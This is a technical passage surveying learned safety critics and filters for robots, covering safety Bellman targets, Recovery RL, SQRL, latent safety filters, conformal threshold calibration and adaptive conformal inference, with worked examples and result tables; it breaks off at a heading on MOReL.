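Suppose a robot handles a mug. In state A the mug stands on the table, in B it is tipping over the edge, and in C it lies broken on the floor. From A the robot can hold the mug, which keeps it in A, or push it, which leads to B. B leads to C whatever the robot does, and C is permanent. The margins are 1 in A, 0.5 in B and −1 in C. The margin in B is positive because nothing has broken yet. The table shows both targets for γ = 0.9. The careless policy pushes half the time, and the careful one always holds.

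| State and action | Discounted risk, careless policy | Discounted risk, careful policy | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hold | 0.66 | 0 | 1 |
| A, push | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.67 |
| B, any action | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Holding the mug is harmless, yet its risk is 0.66 under the careless policy, because that policy will probably push later. The worst margin does not depend on what the task policy does next, so one critic of this kind can check several planners. But the critic assumes that a safe policy will take over competently when needed. If the real controller cannot carry out the safest action, a positive V overstates the margin.

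Without discounting, the second equation becomes V(z) = min{l(z), max V(next z)}, which does not determine the value of A. Holding leads back to A, so every number from −1 to 1 satisfies the equation, and training could stop at any of them. In the terms of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the update is not a contraction, so repeating it is not guaranteed to make different starting estimates converge. With discounting, the only solution for A is 1.

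Discounting also makes the critic underestimate the danger of distant violations. Suppose the mug took n steps to fall, each with a margin of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the value at the start of the fall would be 0.5 − 1.5·0.9ⁿ, which is positive from n = 11 onwards, so the critic would accept a state that leads to certain failure. With γ = 0.99, this happens only from n = 110. The discounted probability has the same weakness. With γ = 0.9, it is just under 0.1 for an inevitable violation 22 steps away.

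A high γ creates a different problem in practice. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues found that raising γ too far spread high risk estimates over most of the state space and left the critic hardly able to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

### How a critic learns from failures

Both targets require examples of violations. A simulator can label states automatically, a sensor may detect violations, or a person can label recorded images. For several navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered simulated agents into the nearest obstacle. Even then, only 455 of the 8,000 transitions in one dataset contained a violation.

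Training spreads this information backwards. If all estimates in the mug example start at 0, the first pass over the data sets the risk of C to 1. The second pass raises B to 0.9, and the third raises pushing from A to 0.81. If a mistake causes a failure 50 steps later, its estimated risk would stay at 0 until about the 50th pass. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

Rare failures make the problem worse. If one transition in 1,000 is a violation, a network that always predicts zero risk has a low average error, and a few examples may have little effect on its estimates for similar states. The worst-margin target is also biased upward because it takes the highest estimated value over all actions. Suppose ten recovery actions each have a true value of −0.2, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate averages about +0.11,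 so an unrecoverable state appears recoverable. The same selection effect causes errors in planning, but here it occurs during training.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies less on bootstrapping by using longer stretches of each recorded trajectory. Its critic predicts the worst margin under a fixed policy. This target mixes the two above. For each training example, the method draws a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1−λ), and takes the worst margin observed over those steps. It includes the critic's estimate of the last state only with probability δⁿ. With λ = 0.99 the average is 100 steps, and with δ = 0.99 a 100-step segment uses the critic's estimate 37% of the time.

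In the discounted equation, γ has to be below 1 for stable training but close to 1 for accuracy. The new method also separates these requirements, using δ for stability and λ for accuracy. On simulated and real humanoid robots, it located the boundary of the safe set and estimated margins more accurately than one-step methods. Some bias may remain in the labels, because the researchers assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a recording would stay safe.

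Critics can also overestimate risk. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the data include an early policy that acted at random, the critic may rate even a cautious action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore train the critic on a policy that the critic itself restricts. In the mug example, a risk limit of 0.7 would block pushing and permit holding. The restricted policy would then always hold, and the estimated risk of holding would fall from 0.66 to 0.

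### Early safety critics

Three methods from 2020 established safety critics, mainly as a way to reduce accidents while a robot is learning. They estimated the discounted probability of failure from labels that marked each state as a failure or not.

SQRL, a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, first trains a critic and a policy on an easier task where failures are acceptable, then uses the critic to restrict the policy on a harder one. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the limit and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

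A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of episodes with SQRL and about three times as often without a critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of episodes. The agent went around the pits when the limit was 0.05 and between them when it was 0.2. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with the other methods, but its task score was lower than with the unconstrained method.

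The proof of SQRL's safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its training data cover every state and action in the new task. Srinivasan and colleagues left unfamiliar states and actions for later work.

Recovery RL uses two policies: a task policy trained to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained only to lower the estimated risk. The recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a limit. The task policy still trains as if its own proposal had caused what happened next, so it can learn that risky proposals do not lead to the intended result. When trained without this substitution, it rarely completed the task.

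Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated tasks. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was about three times higher, though with only three runs per method. In one robot-arm task, the method worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions, a twentieth of the standard number, but it did much worse if the critic wasn't trained before the task began.

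In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. The critic had recognised the danger, but either the warning came too late or the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Better predictions would have prevented these failures only if they had also come earlier.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate risk. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-learning methods, with similar or better task rewards. A version that used disagreement among several critics also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

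Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, quite a few failures occurred early on because the critic was still inaccurate. A proven upper limit on the probability of failure holds at every update, but it contains a term multiplied by 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The limit can therefore easily exceed 1, and it is then uninformative because no probability is greater than 1.

### Latent safety filters

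The early critics mostly learned from interaction with a simulator or robot. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved this learning into a world model, so the robot does not have to make further mistakes in reality. They call the result a latent safety filter and build it as follows:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions, including some failures.
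2. Train a classifier l(z) that gives positive scores to the latents of safe images and negative scores to those of unsafe ones.
3. Encode a recorded image and run the world model forward from it. In the first experiment these rollouts had 25 steps, to keep predictions close to the data.
4. Train a critic on the predicted states with the discounted safety Bellman equation, along with a safe policy that chooses the action with the highest value.
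5. In operation, predict the next latent for each proposed action. If its value is above a threshold, execute the action. Otherwise, execute the safe policy's action.

The classifier's training loss stops changing once an image's margin is far enough from zero on the correct side. The margins therefore separate safe from unsafe images but have no physical unit, so a margin of 0.4 does not correspond to any distance.

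The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer to avoid a circular obstacle. Whether the car can still avoid the obstacle can be computed exactly for every position and heading. The critic, which received an image and the car's heading, correctly accepted 75.9% of states as safe and correctly rejected 21.7% as unsafe. It wrongly rejected 2.1% and wrongly accepted 0.3%. Starting from 250 states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the safe policy avoided it in 240 cases. A version trained on the car's true position succeeded in 246.

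In another version of the test, the world model's training data contained no right turns. As a result, the critic falsely rejected states in which only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. If the model had instead wrongly predicted that a manoeuvre would work, the critic could have missed a hazard.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The base policy had learned with a penalty for toppling a block. The researchers also trained a SQRL-style critic in the same world model, so the two targets can be compared. The table shows results from 50 trials.

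| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had the fewest violations and never prevented the robot from finishing. It had 10 violations in 50 trials, compared with 14 for SQRL at the looser limit, but this difference could be due to chance. SQRL's sensitivity to its limit is clearer, since halving the limit prevented three more violations but left 33 more trials unfinished.

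In one recorded failure, the critic's value became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the violation at step 28, when they had fallen. The critic gave a warning 14 steps earlier, but such a warning can help prevent a fall only if the fall is still avoidable.

In the third test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers labelled the spills by hand. A deliberately flawed policy, trained by imitating people who lifted sealed bags from the wrong end, spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth emptied 24% of the bag, whereas the flawed policy alone often spilled about 85%.

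The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 trials both with and without it. The filter also slowed or stopped a human operator's dangerous movements and let a secure grasp proceed.

### What the headline figures leave out

Nakamura and colleagues summarise the critic's accuracy with an F1 score of 0.984. This figure comes from the simulated car, not from the bag, where nobody knows the correct answer for every state. The F1 score combines two kinds of error for whichever class counts as positive, and here the positive class is "safe":

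F1 = 2·0.759 / (2·0.759 + 0.003 + 0.021) = 0.984

Most states were safe, so even a critic that accepted everything would have an F1 score of 0.876 with "safe" as the positive class. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the latent critic scores 0.948. F1 also gives missed hazards and false refusals the same weight. With "safe" as the positive class, the critic with access to the car's true position scored 0.987, slightly higher than the latent critic, but it missed 5.0% of unsafe states, compared with 1.4% for the latent critic.

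The 63.6% reduction comes from testing one flawed policy in 15 trials per condition. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 4 spills in 15 trials, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be between 11% and 52%. The policy also made one particular mistake, which the training data included. A planner that searches for new ways to complete a task may fail in ways the data do not include.

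The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of different colours and in front of a new background, but it failed with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the plain M&M's, the safe policy took over before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the world model could not predict how they would move. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and they give no formal guarantee for it.

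### Hazards that the latent does not contain

A safety critic also lacks any information that the latent state leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes an estimation gap, where the robot cannot tell whether a violation is happening now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a violation but not foresee it.

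To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, but a colour camera shows at most that some wax has melted. The researchers trained one world model and filter with both cameras and another with the colour camera alone. The filter trained with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the one trained with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

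The second filter often intervened early, but its safe policy then left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat even if the robot lifted the pan, so lifting had little predicted benefit. The colour-only model's F1 score, a common accuracy measure, hardly revealed this fault. It was 0.899 for predictions of safety 16 steps ahead on recorded trajectories.

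Kim and colleagues propose a more sensitive check based on mutual information, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label. They train a simple classifier on the encoded observation and use it to estimate the share of that uncertainty the observation removes. For the wax, the share was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared ones. The corresponding accuracies, 87% and 97%, are much closer because most examples were safe.

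The check does not reveal whether the world model can predict a violation before it happens, as their second experiment shows. A robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a violation meant spilling more than five grains. A colour image shows spilled rice clearly, so the share was 0.96. But before the spill, a full bottle looks like an empty one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper, which can register the bottle's weight, did so once. This experiment used the classifier on short rollouts without a learned critic, so the errors came from the predictions that a critic would learn from.

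For the wax, using an infrared camera only during training was enough to correct the robot's response. The researchers trained a model to predict infrared as well as colour images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although colour images still did not show the temperature. The model had apparently learned that lifting cools the wax, but not when lifting becomes necessary, so its filter intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. For the rice, Kim and colleagues instead adjusted the threshold by conformal calibration, which limits missed hazards but leads to more refusals.

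*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short proof of the underlying limit. If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the action must treat them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. A larger critic or more training cannot change this.

A designer can use safety labels in three ways: train a classifier on the latent states of an already trained world model, include the labels in the world model's own training (as in SafeDreamer, which also plans with its model), or train a separate encoder for the safety filter. In a comparison on a navigation task with camera images, the separate encoder separated safe and unsafe cases best. It can recover details that the world model's encoder discarded, but not information the camera never recorded, such as the weight of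 a bottle.

### When a planner searches against the critic

In most of the tests above, the critic checked one action at a time from a policy or a person. A planner can instead apply the critic to thousands of candidate plans, so the selection effect also applies to the critic's errors.

Suppose a critic misses 1% of unsafe plans. If a policy proposes a single unsafe plan, the critic stops it 99% of the time. But suppose a planner draws 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are unsafe shortcuts with higher reward than any safe plan. On average, three of these pass the critic. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%, and the planner then chooses an unsafe plan. Real errors tend to cluster because similar plans receive similar scores, so none may pass, or many may. CEM makes the second case worse by sampling more plans like those that passed.

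Few experiments, if any, isolate this effect for safety critics. Evidence that planners exploit learned cost functions and world models suggests that it occurs, but Recovery RL provides a partial counterexample. One version of its recovery policy was a planner that searched for actions with the lowest total risk over several predicted steps. In the robot-arm tasks, it did much better than a network trained for the same purpose. Thananjeyan and colleagues think planning compensated for some of the critic's errors. However, this planner faced a milder form of the problem because it had no task reward that could favour dangerous short cuts.

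Pessimistic training tries to make the remaining errors harmless by raising the estimated risk of actions that the data do not support. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the critic's training loss that raises the risk of actions the current policy prefers and lowers the risk of actions in the data. For a simple table of values, each update gives

Q(s, a) = usual target + α·(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

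where π is the probability that the policy takes the action, β is the action's share of the data in that state, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.05, an action that the policy takes 60% of the time but that makes up 20% of the data has 0.10 added to its risk. If the policy takes an action 10% of the time and it makes up 40% of the data, its risk falls by 0.04.

The average estimate over the policy's own actions never falls below the usual target, but the estimates for other actions can. A planner may choose an action that the policy almost never takes. To protect a planner, the designer would have to raise the estimated risk of the actions its search tends to select, and retrain the critic when the search changes.

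A simpler method is to train several critics and use the highest risk estimate, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do with two. If each missed 5% of hazards independently, both would miss only 0.25%. For the world model, Nakamura and colleagues similarly suggest sampling several possible next states and using the worst. UNISafe, a later filter, goes further and treats unfamiliar predictions themselves as violations. These methods help where the estimates vary, but critics trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Two critics with only a colour camera could both rate a pan of wax as safe when it is already too hot.

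## Choosing a safety critic's threshold

A safety critic gives each action a score, and the designer chooses the score at which the filter blocks an action. A stricter threshold blocks more hazardous actions but also more safe ones, which may keep the machine from doing its job. The critic's accuracy is a poor guide to this choice because hazards are usually rare.

### Rare hazards and false refusals

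Suppose one action in 10,000 is hazardous, and a critic refuses 98% of hazardous actions and 1% of safe ones. In a million actions, it refuses 98 of the 100 hazardous ones and accepts 2. It also refuses 9,999 safe actions, so only 98 of its 10,097 refusals, about 1%, are correct. Its overall accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% that a critic would get by accepting every action.

At ten actions per second, this filter would interrupt the robot unnecessarily about once every ten seconds. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could refuse only about one safe action in 10,000.

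Test data can hide the problem if they contain more hazards than normal operation. In a maze dataset from Mootz and colleagues, 16.8% of actions are hazardous, so 95% of refusals by a critic with the same two error rates would be correct. The ROC curve, a common summary of a classifier, plots the share of hazards caught against the share of safe cases refused. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that such summaries do not depend on how common hazards are, so they cannot show what share of refusals will be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where even a good test for a rare condition can produce many false alarms.

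*Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a driving system that listens for hazards the camera cannot see. When its threshold was set to allow false alarms in at most 1% of short time windows, the system raised 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, compared with 262 at a 5% limit. These hourly rates are rough because the hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, so the rate of 58 per hour is based on six alarms.

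### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a limit δ on the miss rate, the share of hazards that the filter accepts. The procedure below assumes that a higher score means greater danger.

1. Train the critic and make no further changes to it.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in the training.
3. Compute the critic's score for each hazard and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
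4. Calculate k = ⌊δ(n+1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score.
5. In operation, refuse every action that scores at or above the threshold.

With nine calibration hazards and a limit of 20%, k is 2 and the threshold is the second-lowest score. If a new hazard resembles the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if its score is one of the lowest two, which has a probability of 20%.

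Mootz and colleagues used 598 hazards and a limit of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, they set the threshold at the 11th-smallest score. The probability of accepting a new hazard is then 11/599, or 1.8%.

The guarantee requires k to be at least 1, which takes at least 49 hazards for a 2% limit and 9,999 for a limit of one in 10,000. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the smallest enforceable miss rate as 1/(n+1), which is 3.8% for the 25 unsafe flights in its quadcopter tests. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that with only nine hazards and a 5% limit, any warning system that relies only on the order of the scores must give a false warning in at least half of all safe situations.

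The calibration limits the miss rate for any critic, but the number of false refusals depends on how well the critic separates safe actions from hazards. If the scores were random numbers, a 2% limit on misses would make the filter refuse about 98% of safe actions. With a good critic, false refusals can be rare. In tests on driving and robotic grasping, Luo and colleagues kept false warnings below 1% in many cases, mostly with about 50 unsafe examples.

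A designer can instead calibrate the threshold on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this by recording the highest score in each successful run and setting the threshold near the top of those values. It also describes a method that limits both false alarms and late or missed warnings. If no threshold meets both limits, that method sets none, and the designer needs a better critic or looser limits.

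### An average over calibration sets

The 2% limit applies to an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that any one set gives a somewhat different result. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the results follow a beta distribution when the examples are independent and come from the same source. For miss rates, the distribution is Beta(k, n+1−k).

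With 598 hazards and k = 11, the true miss rate is between 1.0% and 2.8% for 90% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 2% for about 35% of them. With 49 hazards and k = 1, the miss rate exceeds 5% for about 8% of sets. A designer who wants 95% confidence that a particular filter misses no more than 2% of hazards can use the 7th-smallest of the 598 scores instead of the 11th, but the filter will then make more false refusals.

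Misses may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues compare a single driver with a company that runs a large fleet. A low probability of a missed warning is reassuring for the driver, who may meet only one serious hazard in a lifetime. But if one miss makes others more likely, the company could have many at once, even though the probability of a miss was low for each hazard. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets.

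### When the planner changes the hazards

The guarantee assumes that the new hazard and the calibration hazards are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. A planner can break this assumption because its actions determine which hazards it encounters. As *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains, a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next policy.

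*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Data on such crossings may not apply once the car accelerates, because the pedestrian may react differently. The method recalibrates after each change of plan and adds a margin for the effect of the next change. If pedestrians stay within 1.5 metres of their predicted paths under the current plan, and the new plan can shift those paths by at most 0.3 metres, the car allows 1.8 metres. The method requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the car.

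*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem: picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the data understate. The same selection effect leads a planner to choose overestimated plans. The paper's method starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more often the new policy may take any action. With a limit of 3, the new policy may take an action at most 30% of the time if the safe policy takes it 10% of the time. The method calibrates this limit on data from the safe policy, starting low and raising it only while the estimated risk stays acceptable. The tests covered medical question answering and molecule design, among other tasks, but not robot planners.

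### How the latent affects false refusals

Mootz and colleagues compared how many safe actions a filter refuses with each of three latents, at the same limit on misses. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show where the block is. Each action consists of five pushes, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses the action. An action counts as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

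The researchers tested three encoders, one for each way of using safety labels. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without the labels, the jointly trained latent from a world model that also learned to predict them, and the safety latent from a separate encoder. The planner used the original world model in every test, and only the filter changed.

Their measure, the overlap, groups similar situations. They divided each latent space into 100 regions and the actions into nine groups, which gives 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose a dataset has 100 safe actions in three cells:

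- Cell A has 60 safe actions and no hazards.
- Cell B has 30 safe actions and one hazard.
- Cell C has 10 safe actions and 20 hazards.

The overlap is 40%. To refuse every hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of B and C, including their 40 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so 40% is the lowest possible share of false refusals. The same argument proves that, for any number of cells, the overlap is the lowest share of false refusals such a filter can have while refusing every hazard.

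The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Increasing the number of cells from 100 to 200 reduced it from about 96% to 85% for the planner latent and from about 45% to 37% for the safety latent. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero. It is therefore useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

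The test of whether each latent recorded the block used 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is moved so that the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses only the hazardous action. The table shows the results with a 2% limit on misses.

| Latent | Overlap | Scene pairs in one cell | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused |
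|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 96–97% | 100% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 98% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Safety latent | 44–46% | 9% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted close to 2% of hazards, but the one using the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the others. The planner latent contained almost no information about the block. The filter using it made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both 484 times and accepting both 116 times. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little.

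The difference was larger at stricter limits. With a 0.2% limit, false refusals rose to 67% of safe actions with the planner latent and 28% with the safety latent. With a 20% limit, all three filters refused about 4%.

Even a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% limit, more than the filter with the safety latent. The separate encoder apparently put the relevant information into a form the classifier could use more easily.

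### Hazards that an overall limit hides

The filter with the planner latent met its overall limit but accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. This can happen when one kind of hazard is a small part of the total. For example, if a tenth of hazards involve the block, and a filter misses 15% of those and 0.5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is just under 2%.

One solution is to calibrate each kind of hazard separately. Luo and colleagues build on a version of conformal prediction that gives a separate guarantee for each category of data. A designer could calculate one threshold for walls and another for the block, then use the lower of the two for every action. Each kind of hazard would then have an average miss rate of at most 2%. But the designer would need at least 49 calibration hazards of each kind and would have to know the kinds in advance. If the latent does not contain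 the block, the lower threshold would also make the critic reject many more safe actions.

### The calibrated filters with a planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal or touched something, or after 60 actions. The first three columns of figures cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the contact columns cover all 150. "Stopped" means that the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything.

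| Filter | Braked at least once | Stopped | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two latents led to even fewer contacts, but their filters stopped the planner in most episodes. Because a ball that doesn't move can't hit anything, their low contact rates are weak evidence that they detect hazards.

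The 2% guarantee does not cover this test because the filters were calibrated on random actions rather than the planner's own proposals. Extending the guarantee to those proposals is left for future work. The 2% limit applies to each hazardous action separately, so an episode with several of them has a higher chance of at least one miss. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model, although they agree with the earlier evidence that a filter cannot react to a hazard missing from its latent.

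### Adaptive conformal inference

If conditions change during operation, the controller can keep adjusting the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method for this and tested it on data such as stock prices. It makes a prediction with a margin of error, checks whether the outcome fell within the margin, and updates a working error rate α_t:

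α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, λ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t widens the margin at the next step. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01, so one error cancels four successes.

The guarantee follows from this balance. If errors kept occurring on more than a fifth of steps, α_t would fall below zero. The margin would then become infinite, making errors impossible until α_t recovered. After T steps, the average error rate is therefore within (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + λ)/(Tλ) of the target, where α₁ is the starting value. If α₁ is also 0.2, this bound is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the guarantee still holds when a planner changes the hazards it meets.

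Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the method to a safety critic trained on the worst future margin, so here a higher value means greater safety. Their filter, ACoFi, repeats these steps:

1. The critic estimates the value Q of the action that the task policy proposes.
2. The filter accepts the action if Q is at least q + γε + (1−γ)l. Otherwise, the learned safe policy acts.
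3. After the action, the controller encodes the new observation and calculates R, the value that the critic's training rule would now give the action.
4. The filter records how much the critic overestimated safety, max(Q − R, 0), and counts an error if this exceeds q.
5. It updates α_t and sets q so that a share 1 − α_t of the recorded overestimates are no larger.

In the formula, γ is the critic's discount factor, ε is the desired safety margin and l is the current distance to the nearest obstacle. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and l = 3, the threshold is q + 0.158. The filter then accepts an action with a value of 0.5 if the critic has been accurate and q is 0.2, but rejects it if recent errors have raised q to 0.5.

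### Limits of a long-run average

ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, at most a fraction α of steps lead to a state whose learned value is below the filter's predicted limit. This guarantee covers the critic's own values, not collisions. Cao and Bansal (2026) note in *When World Models Lie* that the recorded overestimates can remain small when the world model is wrong.

The average error rate also doesn't show how likely an error is at any particular moment. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström, 2024) shows that the guarantee comes entirely from the feedback rule and holds even if the predictions are random. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also warns that useless methods can meet a long-run target. For example, a filter that ignored the critic, refused four actions in a row and then accepted any action at the fifth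 step would have an error rate of at most 20% over complete cycles.

Controlling the long-run average error rate more tightly can make individual predictions less reliable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this is unavoidable if the average must approach its target faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. When conditions are stable, the error probability at individual steps is further from the target under such a method than under ordinary conformal calibration. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size is one such method, since its average approaches the target at a rate of 1/T, and its threshold never settles on a fixed value.

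The update is also the same size for a near miss and a catastrophe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) increases the correction in proportion to the damage when an error coincides with a violation. In its experiments, this reduced the frequency of violations and the average damage they caused, compared with the standard method. But the correction comes only after the damage, so it cannot prevent the first serious failure.

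### ACoFi in simulation

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without entering two obstacles. Each run lasted about 600 steps. Under the training conditions, the learned value fell below the safety margin in 15.0 steps per run without a filter, 1.2 with a fixed threshold and none with ACoFi. When random disturbances affected both speed and steering, the figures were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4. The car always reached the goal. Under the training conditions, ACoFi used the safe policy in 22 steps, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold, so some of its advantage may come from greater caution.

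CarGoal, a harder task, had fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if its learned value is below zero.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
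| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With α = 0.4, ACoFi used the safe policy slightly less than the fixed threshold did, yet it had under a third as many unsafe steps, so greater caution does not explain this result. ACoFi apparently intervened at better moments. But every filter reduced the number of goals reached by more than three quarters, and the safe policy was in control over 40% of the time. The critic that controlled the filter also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the table does not show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

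## Detecting when the world model is wrong

ACoFi relies on the safety critic's own estimates, so it may fail to adjust its threshold when the world model is wrong. A trigger (the signal and threshold that determine when a fallback controller takes over) needs more direct evidence of model error. Engineers mainly use ensemble disagreement, novelty (distance from the training data) and prediction error (the gap between the model's prediction and the later sensor readings).

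Suppose a robot pushes a block across a floor that has just become slippery. Three separately trained models predict that the block will stop after 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 cm, and the camera image looks like thousands of training images. Checks for model disagreement and novel inputs therefore give no warning, but the block slides 14 cm. The robot can calculate the prediction error of about 4 cm only after the block has moved.

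| Signal | What it measures | When it is available | Errors that leave it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | How much separately trained models differ about the next state | Before the action, at every step of a rollout | Errors that all the models share |
| Novelty | How far a state, or a state and action, lies from the training data | Before the action | Changed physics in a familiar scene, and wrong predictions that look familiar |
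| Prediction error | How far the observed state lies from the predicted one | After the action | Errors about later steps, and differences that the latent omits |

### MOReL's halt state

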